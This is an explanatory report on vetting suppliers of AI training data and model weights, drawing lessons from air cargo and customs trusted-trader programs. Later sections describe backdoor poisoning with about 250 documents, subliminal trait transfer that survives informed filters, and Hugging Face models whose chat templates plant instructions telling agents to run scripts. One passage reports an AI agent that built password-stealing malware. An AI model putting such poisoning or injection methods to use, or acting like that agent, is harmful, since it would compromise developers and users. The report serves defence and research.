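Some sites that joined misunderstood what they had agreed to. A representative of one forwarder told the auditors that its certified sites could screen a share of their cargo on some days and none on others, but TSA required them to screen a share every day. The auditors found two such misreadings and two cases of doubtful training material, including a company that had compiled its instructions for using explosives detection equipment from public information on the Internet. These cases show that certification did not guarantee that a site understood the rules, but the auditors did not choose the firms at random, so we can't tell from four cases how common the problems were.

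Even a correctly trained employee may have been using a poor test. A 2009 pilot study by TSA's parent department found that one common method, swabbing the outside of a package for traces of explosives, was poor at detecting explosives inside cargo. TSA disputed the finding and continued to allow the method while testing the equipment. In 2021, GAO's *Air Cargo Security* raised a similar concern about a newer scanner, recommending that TSA verify that its detection rate in the field matched its laboratory results before approving it. GAO lists that recommendation as open.

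TSA's main evidence of progress in 2010 was that the industry had screened 68% of domestic cargo by weight, a figure based on the screening firms' own reports. TSA inspectors looked at the firms' screening logs but did not compare them with the totals the firms had submitted, so a mistaken or deliberately false total could go unchecked into the agency's reports to Congress. TSA has since introduced a way to verify the data, according to GAO.

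TSA also did too few inspections. It planned two full inspections a year for each of its 583 certified participants, or 1,166 in all, but inspectors would have had to at least double their pace to do that many. Between a quarter and a third of the certified sites had never had one. By an official estimate, the program might eventually have about 5,600 participants, although TSA doubted it would grow that fast.

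The program also hardly covered cargo that arrived from abroad on one passenger flight and transferred to a domestic one. TSA did not require screening between the flights, although by industry estimates these transfers made up about 30% of domestic cargo. TSA reasoned partly that the inbound flight resembled a screening method it had once approved, but much of the cargo on inbound flights was also exempt from screening. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by inspecting every new dataset but accepting data bundled with a base model because earlier products had used it without trouble.

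### The 2010 parcel bombs from Yemen

In October 2010, a tip from Saudi intelligence led officials to two parcels sent from Yemen to addresses in Chicago. They found bombs hidden in printer cartridges, one at Dubai airport and the other at East Midlands Airport in England. Both parcels had already traveled by air without anyone detecting the explosives, so the plot exposed a failure of screening rather than of the Known Shipper program.

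Four months earlier, GAO had reported that TSA did not expect to meet its deadline for screening cargo arriving from abroad on passenger flights, because it had much less authority over foreign shippers. That requirement did not cover all-cargo flights. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Air Cargo Shipments, Operations, and Facilities* describes a debate over whether to screen all cargo, including on all-cargo aircraft, or to concentrate on the riskiest shipments. US agencies began testing a system that vets information about shipments in advance, especially those from overseas.

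A tip can succeed where screening fails because officials then know which parcel to open. Similarly, if a researcher found a poisoned file in a public dataset and published its hash, B could look for that hash in its manifests.

### A customs program that rewards trusted firms

Someone has to notice when a trusted firm stops deserving trust. The best evidence on this comes from the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has run since November 2001. Firms that volunteer agree to meet security standards on matters such as staff background checks and container seals. In return, they can get faster processing and fewer inspections.

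CBP admits a firm after reviewing its paperwork, and the firm becomes conditionally eligible for benefits. A specialist then visits the firm, within a year if practicable, and must visit again at least every four years. As a firm rises through the program's three tiers, CBP may lower its shipments' risk scores, which generally makes an inspection less likely. The program has nearly 11,000 participants and a staff of 157. In fiscal year 2023, its participants accounted for more than half of US cargo imports by value.

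GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) examined the program's record for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. About 4% of participants, or 480, were involved in roughly 2,200 security incidents, about 1% of the 215,000 recorded across the cargo supply chain. Two thirds of the 480 were involved in only one incident. Nearly half of the 2,200 incidents involved drugs, and others involved counterfeit goods, weapons parts and people entering the country illegally.

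Participants bring in half the country's imports and cause 1% of the incidents, but this comparison may make them look safer than they are. Express delivery carriers, which are hard to compare with importers or trucking companies, were involved in 81% of all incidents. If none of the participants' incidents involved express deliveries, participants would account for about 5% of the remaining 41,000 or so.

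The count is also doubtful. It came from a spreadsheet that headquarters staff filled in by hand, and it left out incidents that field offices discovered or firms reported themselves. But staff sometimes entered the same incident several times, which could make the total too high. In 39% of the records, nobody had described the seized goods.

Recorded incidents involving participants increased about fourfold between 2023 and 2024. CBP officials said this was because the program began recording small trademark violations and seizures of chemicals used to make fentanyl. Intellectual property cases rose from none in 2023 to 374 in 2024. The earlier figures were therefore low partly because of what CBP chose to record.

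### The airline that stayed in the program

Under CBP's guidance, staff were supposed to formally analyze every incident involving a program participant. They completed 35 analyses in five years, covering fewer than 2% of the incidents. Officials told GAO that staff did an analysis only when the program's leaders asked for one and that the guidance was out of date.

According to CBP's records, it suspended or removed 166 of the 480 participants, though GAO found duplicate and missing entries in those records. Officials preferred to help firms correct their weaknesses before punishing them. That is often sensible, but CBP had no clear criteria for when to stop helping a firm and suspend it.

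In one case GAO describes, officers seized prescription medication that an airline was carrying in September 2021. Program staff recorded that they would not analyze the incident but did not record why, and the airline kept its status. It was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and another incident occurred the same day. By the end of September, there had been 76 incidents since the reinstatement, and GAO found no record of further action.

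These numbers need careful reading because an airline carries other firms' goods and may not know what is in them, and because staff sometimes recorded every participant connected with a shipment before deciding who was to blame. The wider recording rules may also explain some of the increase in 2024. But if the airline was blameless, CBP should have been able to show how it reached that conclusion.

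CBP had also failed to plan for such cases. Officials said they had not estimated the staff time needed to respond to incidents, partly because they did not expect participants to be involved in any. The law requires CBP to review the program's security standards every year, but the 2020 update was the first since 2001.

CBP accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, and by May 2026 GAO had marked them all as implemented. CBP now plans to audit a random sample of incident records every quarter, including reports from field offices and the firms themselves. It has also written down which kinds of incident should lead to which penalties. GAO closed the recommendations based on CBP's new plans and procedures, so it is too early to tell whether these changes have improved security.

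### Why few discoveries are weak evidence of safety

Even a complete count of CTPAT incidents would be hard to interpret, because the underlying database includes only seizures, and officers usually have to inspect a shipment before they can seize anything in it. A firm that faces fewer inspections will tend to have fewer recorded incidents, even if it is no safer than other firms.

Suppose a group of trusted firms and a group of other firms each send 100,000 shipments, and in each group one shipment in 1,000 contains contraband. Customs officers inspect a random 1% of the trusted firms' shipments and a random 5% of the others', and they find all the contraband in the shipments they inspect.

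| | Trusted firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Shipments with contraband | 100 | 100 |
| Inspections | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected discoveries | 1 | 5 |
| Discoveries per 1,000 inspections | 1 | 1 |

The trusted firms appear to be five times as safe, although both groups are equally bad. In general,

expected discoveries = *N* × *c* × *i* × *d*

where *N* is the number of shipments, *c* is the share that contain contraband, *i* is the share that officers inspect, and *d* is the chance that an inspection finds contraband if it is there. A low number of discoveries could mean that *c* is low, but it could also mean that *i* or *d* is. If the trusted firms were four times as likely as the others to ship contraband, officers would still expect only four discoveries among them, compared with five among the others.

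Dividing the number of discoveries by the number of inspections, as in the last row, solves this problem, but only if the inspections are random. If officers open a trusted firm's shipments only after a tip, they will find contraband in a large share of the few they open, and the firm will look worse than it is.

A program that inspects trusted firms very rarely may also never collect enough evidence to tell whether they deserve lighter scrutiny. If one shipment in 1,000 contains contraband, officers who inspect 1,000 shipments at random still have a 37% chance of finding none.

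The same thing can easily happen with AI suppliers. If B reads 20 of every 10,000 notes from hospital C and 100 of every 10,000 from a new data broker, it will probably record more faults in the broker's files. If B then checks C even less because of its better record, the comparison becomes even less fair. Some faults, such as backdoors, can take months to appear, so a clean record may only mean that nobody has triggered them yet.

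### Carnival Booth and the value of random checks

An attacker can also look for whoever gets reduced inspections. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper written for an MIT course, criticized CAPS, a computer system that US aviation authorities had introduced to screen airline passengers. CAPS selected passengers for extra scrutiny if they fitted a profile of likely terrorists. The paper argues that this made the system less secure than choosing passengers at random.

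A terrorist group can send its members on ordinary flights with nothing illegal in their bags and see who gets extra checks. It repeats the flights until it knows which members are not selected for extra checks, then gives one of them a bomb. The test flights carry little risk because the checks would find nothing illegal.

Chakrabarti and Strauss support the argument with statistics and a computer simulation. A simpler calculation with invented numbers illustrates it. Suppose staff can search 10% of passengers. If they choose everyone at random, each attacker has a 10% chance of being searched. Now suppose they use a profile to pick 8% of passengers and choose the other 2% at random from everybody else. A passenger who doesn't fit the profile then has only about a 2.2% chance of being searched.

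Even if the profile is good enough to select half of all terrorists, there is a 97% chance that it misses at least one member of a group of five, assuming that it selects each of them independently. After a few test flights, the group knows which member the profile misses, and sending that person cuts the risk of a search from 10% to 2.2%.

Against attackers who don't test the system, the profile would be far better, since it would select about half of them for a search. The argument therefore depends on attackers being able to run tests easily and on the profile staying the same long enough for them to use the results. Both are likely to be true for a list of trusted suppliers. A vendor normally knows whether it is on the list, because fewer checks are the reward for joining.

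If B stops inspecting vendors after ten clean deliveries, for example, an attacker can deliver ten clean datasets and poison the eleventh. An attacker who doesn't want to wait can hijack an established supplier's releases, as happened with TanStack and Red Hat.

Random checks make such tests much less useful. If every delivery has a 10% chance of a thorough inspection, an attacker who got through ten times still faces a 10% chance on the next attempt. B could inspect every delivery from new vendors and 10% of deliveries from trusted ones, as long as the rate for trusted vendors never falls to zero and nobody can predict which deliveries B will choose.

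Random inspection at a low rate is better at catching repeated misconduct than a single attack. At a 5% rate, a vendor that sends 20 bad datasets has a 64% chance of having at least one inspected, while an attacker who needs only one bad dataset has a 95% chance of escaping inspection. The inspection must also be able to find the fault.

### What an AI trusted-supplier program would need

B could design its own program to avoid the failures in the cargo schemes. It should approve individual products, much as TSA certifies individual sites, rather than everything a company sells. B might approve the English adult consultation notes that hospital C produces with a particular version of its export software. If C later offers children's records or machine translations, B should treat them as new products, because C's skill with adult notes is weak evidence of its skill with the others.

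B should also decide which checks an approved supplier can skip. Comparing hashes and scanning for malicious code are quick enough to do on every file. Having a clinician compare notes with the original records is expensive, so a good supplier could earn less frequent checks of this kind.

C should sign its manifest before B announces which notes it will randomly check. Otherwise, C could correct only the notes in the sample. After drawing the sample, B can ask C for the original records and compare them with the notes. Small samples rarely catch a handful of poisoned notes, so B should still run whatever specific checks for poisoning it can, even if C is approved.

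Approvals also need to expire. TSA's last for 36 months and CTPAT's visits can be four years apart, but an AI supplier's product may change completely in that time. A one-year limit would be more reasonable, and some events should end an approval immediately:

- new software for exporting or processing the data
- a new source or subcontractor
- a change of owner
- a security breach at the supplier

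If C installs a new export program in March and it deletes the word "null", an approval from January is of no use. B should also review its questions every year. CTPAT's standards went 19 years without an update, and a questionnaire left unchanged that long is unlikely to cover current attacks.

B should keep one log of all incidents, whether B, a customer or the supplier discovers them. Each entry should identify the affected files by hash and state whether a random check, a targeted check or a complaint revealed the problem. B also needs to record the inspections that found nothing, or it can't calculate the number of faults per inspection. Suppliers may hesitate to report their own mistakes if they could lose their status for it. CTPAT's acting director told GAO that, as far as he knew, firms didn't often report themselves. B could encourage reporting by treating faults that suppliers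 report promptly more leniently than faults they hide.

Suspension should be quick, which is easier if it isn't a ban. If a supplier's only privilege is fewer inspections, B can suspend it by going back to inspecting everything it sends. Suspending an innocent supplier then adds only a few days of work, so B can act on reasonable suspicion and investigate afterward. B should set the criteria in advance, for instance that any altered file or any second serious fault within six months leads to suspension the same day. The supplier could regain its status after explaining the fault, correcting it and passing full inspection on several deliveries.

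B must also deal with the data it has already accepted. Customs officers can stop a suspended firm's next container, but rejecting hospital C's next file doesn't affect models already trained on the last one. B needs a list of the models trained on each delivery so that it can retest or withdraw them.

The number of suppliers should depend on how many B can inspect. TSA certified sites faster than its inspectors could visit them, and CTPAT had fewer than 160 staff for nearly 11,000 firms. A shared program for many AI buyers could afford more inspectors, but it would have to prevent conflicts of interest if suppliers paid for the inspections. Each buyer should remain responsible for its finished product, as airlines are for their cargo.

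### Where cargo is a poor guide

If the drug company searches a box properly and the seal is intact at the airport, the airline has good reason to believe that there is no bomb inside. Hospital C's notes, however, don't reach the clinic in their original form, because B trains a model on them. So an approved supplier and an unbroken chain of custody can assure B about its training data, but not about how the trained model will behave.

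Hazards are also easier to define in air cargo. An employee searching boxes for explosives knows what to look for, even if the equipment is imperfect, and a bomb is dangerous on any flight. Whether a note is dangerous depends on the product, so B has to tell its inspectors what the data is for, and a certificate from another buyer may not help much.

In other ways, data is easier to inspect than cargo. An airline may have to delay a flight or take apart a pallet to check one box, whereas B can examine a copy of C's file for a month without damaging the original. The result also applies to every copy with the same hash. Customs officers inspect trusted firms less often largely because opening every shipment would stop trade. B can run at least the automated checks on every file from every supplier, so it doesn't have that reason to exempt trusted suppliers from them.

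## Checking datasets at the data vendor

Data vendors sell text, images and labels, which they collect from the web, commission from specialists or generate with AI models. An inspector at the vendor can examine this material before anyone trains a model on it. How much this helps depends on how many bad records it takes to cause harm.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies of poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models learn from more text, so this assumption made them look harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and learned from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

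The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest models' training data.

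The same pattern held for fine-tuning data, which is what B buys. The researchers fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

B can use 250 as a planning figure but shouldn't treat it as a safety limit. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and more complicated ones may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the further training that developers normally do before release. In a smaller experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

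### What a random sample can find

Suppose a vendor offers B 10 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. If B reads *k* of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is about

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^*k*

A sample of 10,000 gives B about a 22% chance. For a 95% chance, B has to read about 120,000 documents. At a minute each, that is 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

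Both figures assume that the reader will recognize a poisoned document. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a fluent medical note that leaves out an allergy looks like any other note unless the reader has the original recording. If readers recognize only one poisoned document in ten, B needs to sample 1.2 million documents.

Software can scan a whole dataset, but it also makes mistakes. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that removes 99.9% of the poisoned text from a model's 100 trillion tokens of training data. An attacker would have to supply a thousand times as much poison as without the filter, but that would still be only 0.00029% of the data. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let through enough poison for an attack to work.

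Their example suits a model trained on the open web. In a vendor's file of 10 million documents, a thousandfold increase would mean 250,000 poisoned documents, or one in 40, and the filter would reject nearly all of them. That many rejections should prompt an investigation, provided the vendor reports the number to B and keeps the rejected documents for inspection. But a filter that wrongly rejects 1% of sound documents would also discard about 100,000 of them from this file, and a smaller attack could go unnoticed among these false alarms.

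### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Inspection works much better when the inspector has a list of the exact items to look for. LAION removed 2,236 links from LAION-5B, about one in every 2.5 million, after comparing hashes with lists of known abuse images. A random sample of 120,000 images would have had about a 5% chance of including any of them, whereas the hash comparison covered the whole dataset.

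Such lists contain only images that somebody has already identified. Finding new images, or altered copies of old ones, requires other methods and often a human decision. The vendor also has to repeat the comparison as the lists grow.

LAION released the cleaned dataset in August 2024, after developers had trained Stable Diffusion and many other systems on earlier versions, so the new release could help only models trained later. LAION could not delete the copies others had downloaded, and nobody could recall model weights that were already public. A hash comparison before the first release would have kept the known images out of all those models.

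An early check could have prevented much, but not all, of the permanent damage. It would not have undone the abuse shown in the images, removed them from the websites that hosted them, or caught images added to the lists later.

The damage is also harder to undo once a dataset or a model's weights are public. If B finds unlawful records in its training data, it can withdraw the notes app and train a replacement, although this is expensive. But other people will keep using the weights if B has published them. An upstream check is therefore most valuable for public datasets and for models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

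### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Some data can change a model even though nothing in it looks wrong. This is a particular concern with synthetic data, which AI models generate. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from data written by a "teacher" model, even though the data doesn't mention the trait.

Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes how Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Students that learned from the numbers chose owls as their favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. The team also used teachers with a general tendency toward harmful behavior. Their students acquired the tendency from numbers too, even after the team had removed numbers with negative associations.

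Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary prose. Their teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They told the teacher to love a certain animal and had it reword sentences about unrelated subjects such as microscopes. An AI judge rejected rewordings that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. For comparison, they trained other students on rewordings from a teacher with no favorite animal.

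The students of the teacher that favored dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than the comparison group did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and only two or three points for elephants and wolves. The result for owls could have been chance.

The researchers then gave the teacher sentences hostile to dolphins, such as a claim that they are vicious bullies. Training students on the teacher's faithful rewordings still raised their preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. Someone who read those sentences before training would have expected no change or a drop.

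A second AI judge disputed only about 1% to 2% of the accepted rewordings, but human reviewers did not formally assess them, so slight differences in meaning may have contributed. A fondness for dolphins is also harmless, and the main evidence that more serious traits could spread in the same way comes from the number experiments with harmful teachers.

### Why shared ancestry matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same base model, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights toward the teacher's (summarized in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*).

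A simplified version shows why. Let the base model's weights be *w* and the teacher's be *w* + *d*, where *d* is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the two outputs, one step changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η is a small positive number. To see whether this change points toward the teacher, take its product with *d*:

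*d*ᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η‖*Jd*‖²

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. But the argument doesn't show how far the student moves, so we can't use it to predict which traits will transfer strongly.

It also fails if the student started from a different base model. The difference between the two outputs then reflects everything that distinguishes the models, and a given weight may have a different function in each. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the original experiments, the effect fell almost to zero when a Qwen student learned from GPT-4o's output.

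B should therefore be more wary of synthetic notes from A's base model, or from any related model, than of similar notes from an unrelated one. Related models may have different names and publishers, as Vicuna and Llama do.

### Poison that survives an informed filter

Training data can also be unsafe when the teacher model is unrelated to the student. Draganov and colleagues developed a form of subliminal learning that works across model families. They instructed a teacher to favor Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, collected its short answers to general questions, and filtered out any that hinted at the favored subject. The remaining answers looked like ordinary training data for concise writing. Yet OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked up the teacher's preference when trained on data from Google's Gemma 3.

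The researchers tried 11 defenses that work on the data before training. Some were unrealistically strong. For instance, the researchers told an AI judge which subject the teacher favored and exactly how the attack worked. Another defense had a different model rewrite every answer.

The AI judge and a check for unusual word frequencies both caught every poisoned example in a more conventional backdoor dataset, but neither flagged more than 6% on the new data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the favored subject when asked for its favorite in the relevant category. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

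| Favored subject | After removing a random 10% of the data | After filtering by the informed judge | After rewriting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The random removal is a baseline. Rewriting helped most, especially with Stalin, although GPT-4.1 still named Stalin or a similar figure 37% of the time. In a separate test on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, a classifier trained on real poisoned examples eliminated the preference for Stalin but not the other three. The paper's claim that nobody can filter out this poison is therefore a little too strong, but a real buyer would not know the subject in advance or have labeled examples.

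Unlike Souly's backdoors, this attack depends on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Someone who slips 250 documents into a large file is therefore unlikely to succeed with this attack. The danger is greatest when one model has written most of a dataset, and B can reduce it by mixing in notes from other sources. Mixing helps much less against a conventional backdoor, and it gives B more suppliers to check.

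Questioning a model after training can catch the simplest kind of poisoning. When the researchers asked trained models directly about their favorite things, an AI judge flagged a problem in every test of a model with an ordinary preference, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. The researchers did not formally test whether human readers could spot the poisoned data.

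### Looking for the trait in the weights

If the text reveals no problem, a developer can use data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular behavior. In the simplest version, software calculates the direction in which training on an example moves the model's weights and the direction that would make the behavior more likely. The example's score is the cosine of the angle between them, so it scores 1 if the two directions are the same.

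*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and two others on number sequences that carried animal preferences, using three open models with between 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The most reliable was EK-FAC, which also accounts for how sensitive the model is to changes in different directions.

On one Qwen model, EK-FAC worked well at finding the examples that taught a preference for dogs. Training on only the highest-scoring 30% of examples produced the full effect, and a model trained on only the low-scoring examples didn't acquire the preference. On the same model, the low-scoring examples still taught much of the preference for elephants. On the largest model, ranking whole examples hardly worked except for dogs. Scoring individual tokens worked better, but still unevenly, and the researchers found no consistent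 explanation for the differences.

These methods also need a known behavior to trace, so a buyer like B would have to train the model and notice its preference for dogs before looking for the examples that caused it.

In October 2026, Egan and colleagues proposed a method called STIFLE that doesn't require knowing the trait. It needs several datasets on different tasks, all from the same teacher. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of one base model on each dataset and compares the changes in the weights. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear to about the same extent in each set of changes, whereas the skills for different tasks should vary.

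Suppose the changes from four datasets have two components, with these invented sizes:

| Component | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Task skill | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 0.44 |

The average change is mostly skill, but dividing each mean by its variance makes the trait stand out. With many components that may vary together, the calculation becomes

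*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, *S* is a matrix that records how the changes vary across datasets, and *û* is the estimated direction of the trait.

Egan and colleagues tried this with animal preferences and ten tasks, including number sequences, math problems and news summaries. To test each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine. Removing the right amount of it suppressed the preference without harming performance. When they greatly amplified the direction instead, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An investigator could discover the trait this way without guessing it first.

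The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. A skill that every dataset taught equally could look like a trait. The experiments used one model with 7 billion weights and did not include backdoors. In practice, B would need several datasets that it knows came from the same teacher, and vendors don't necessarily record which teacher produced each dataset.

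### Checking the model that wrote the data

In many of these experiments, asking the teacher model a few questions would have revealed traits that people could not detect by reading its output. The dolphin-loving teacher, for example, would presumably have named dolphins as its favorite animal. Gisler and colleagues therefore suggest tracking where synthetic data comes from and testing the model that generated it. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model generated each synthetic sample and to be especially careful with text from the model they are training.

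Suppose a vendor sells B 20,000 invented consultations. B needs the exact version of the model that generated them, its complete instructions and details of any fine-tuning, so that it can test the model in the configuration the vendor used. The model's name isn't enough, because Gisler's teacher model was an ordinary commercial model whose instructions told it to love dolphins. Without those instructions, the same model's rewordings did not produce the preference.

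Testing the teacher mostly shifts the problem from checking the dataset to identifying and checking the teacher. A teacher with a backdoor may pass every test. The vendor could also name the wrong model, and B couldn't tell from the notes which one was used. Even an honest vendor may not know whether one of its contractors pasted in a chatbot's answers. The test is still worth doing because it takes much less time than reading 20,000 consultations and can reveal traits that the consultations don't show.

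### The Mercor breach

Vendors can also be hacked. Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

The attack on Mercor began two suppliers away, with a security scanner called Trivy that the software library LiteLLM used in its release system. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the system did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it ran a compromised copy that gave attackers the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. On March 24, 2026, the attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which remained available for about 40 minutes.

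Mercor used LiteLLM, and the malware let an intruder into some of its systems between March 24 and March 30. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that the intruder downloaded data. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. Nolan also describes unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

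Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, as The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported in April. The labs were worried about losing trade secrets, such as how they select and label data. Several competitors used the same vendor, so one intrusion could expose secrets from all of them.

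In June, Mercor (2026) announced that outside experts had completed their investigation. It said the effect on customer information was very limited because many customers have Mercor's specialists work on the customers' own platforms. It also said that all frontier labs had increased their work with the company in recent months. Mercor has an obvious interest in giving this impression, and it did not name the labs or say whether Meta had resumed its projects.

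The intruder stole data from Mercor, but neither Mercor nor the journalists who covered the breach have reported that the intruder altered any training data. A buyer whose vendor suffers such an intrusion should still check for changes. If the buyer has signed manifests from before the intrusion, it can compare the files' current hashes with those in the manifests. Work that specialists produced during the intrusion has no earlier version to compare it with, so the buyer would have to inspect it or commission it again.

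A short delay before installing new releases might have prevented the breach, while vetting Mercor's staff or reading its data would not have. Both malicious versions disappeared within the hour, so a firm that waited a day would have avoided them. LiteLLM now plans a waiting period for its own dependencies. The delay would have to allow exceptions for urgent security fixes.

### What a buyer can ask a vendor for

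Much of what B needs to know is available only from the vendor, and B has the most leverage before it signs the contract. These are the main things to ask for:

| Request | How B can use it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A worker number for each item | Find everything else that a suspect contributor produced | The worker may have shared an account or used a chatbot |
| The generating model, its instructions and any fine-tuning | Test the model, and check whether it is related to B's base model | The vendor may not know, or may be wrong |
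| The right to sample any record, including rejected ones | Choose records that the vendor could not prepare in advance | Readers may not recognize the fault |
| Retained originals | Compare a note with its recording or source record | The original may itself be false |
| A log of every change to the data | Find the step that introduced an error | Somebody may have left a step out |
| Prompt notice of security breaches | Compare hashes and stop using suspect files | The vendor may not have noticed the intrusion |

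Worker ID numbers are most useful after B has found a problem. Suppose 500 contractors each wrote 20,000 of the 10 million documents, and one of them wrote all 250 poisoned ones. If B suspects that contractor, it needs to read only about 240 of the contractor's documents for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, compared with about 120,000 from the whole file. If B suspects nobody, it would have to read 240 documents from each of the 500 contractors, again about 120,000 in total.

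B doesn't need the workers' passports. The vendor can verify their identities and give B only the numbers, which leaves fewer copies of the documents to steal. After the Mercor breach, workers brought at least seven class-action lawsuits, as Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal. A vendor should delete each identity document after checking it, unless the law requires otherwise.

The original recordings of consultations raise a similar problem because they are more sensitive than notes without names. Hospital C can keep the recordings and let B's clinician compare a random sample with the notes on site. C should keep them for as long as B uses models trained on the notes, if patients' consent and the law allow it. Without them, B may discover next year that the app drops the word "null" and have no way to find out which notes caused the error.

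B can also test the vendor's filters by planting samples that the filters should reject, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend. If a filter catches all 100 planted samples, B can be about 95% confident that it catches at least 97% of similar ones. To claim 99.9% with the same confidence, B would need about 3,000 samples without a miss. The vendor's staff shouldn't know which samples B planted, and before training, B must remove any that get through. Even a perfect score covers only the kinds of poison that B planted, and the tests of Phantom Transfer show that a good record against familiar poison may be little evidence that a filter will catch a new kind.

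## Checking weights from a base-model supplier

When B downloads base weights, it also takes on the effects of the supplier's training data, which nobody can read from the weights. B must check whether the file is safe to open, whether it contains the model the supplier says it does, and whether that model behaves well. Scanners can detect many unsafe files, and statistical tests can help confirm which model the file contains, but no test reliably finds hidden behavior in a large language model.

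### Malicious files on Hugging Face

Weights are only numbers, but a model repository usually holds other things too. Some repositories include Python code, which the loading software runs if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. Files in pickle, an older format for weights, can run code when they are opened. Most language models also come with a chat template, a small program that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads.

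In October 2026, the firm Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories that seven accounts had posted on Hugging Face. The repositories posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 model. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the most popular one contained no model. Loading it with custom code enabled ran a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process. By October 28, this repository had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads, though Pluto warns that downloads are not the same as infected servers. The operator's main wallet had received about $5,000. Hugging Face removed the first set of accounts, and 19 more repositories appeared within days.

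On November 24, JFrog, another security company, found a similar trick, apparently the work of an AI agent. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and access keys from any machine that loaded it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and so posted its own keys online. Five hours later, the same account published a second fake, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

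B can avoid most such attacks by refusing to run custom code and choosing a format that holds only weights. However, the software that enforces these settings can have bugs. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in a popular library for image generators that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. B should therefore open a new model for the first time on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or patient records.

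### A trojan behind the weights

Another attack needs no permission to run code. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two models that the security project malspark found in November, both from an account called Mir2k. Programs that run GGUF files read the weights from positions listed at the start of the file and ignore anything after the weights. Mir2k put a Windows program there that gives an attacker remote control of the computer.

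The program did nothing by itself. A few days after uploading the files, Mir2k changed their chat templates so that the model began every answer with a line of code for the user to run. Pasting that line into PowerShell, the Windows command tool, would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. Three models from a second account targeted AI agents instead. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their template inserted a fake instruction for the agent to download and run a script, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

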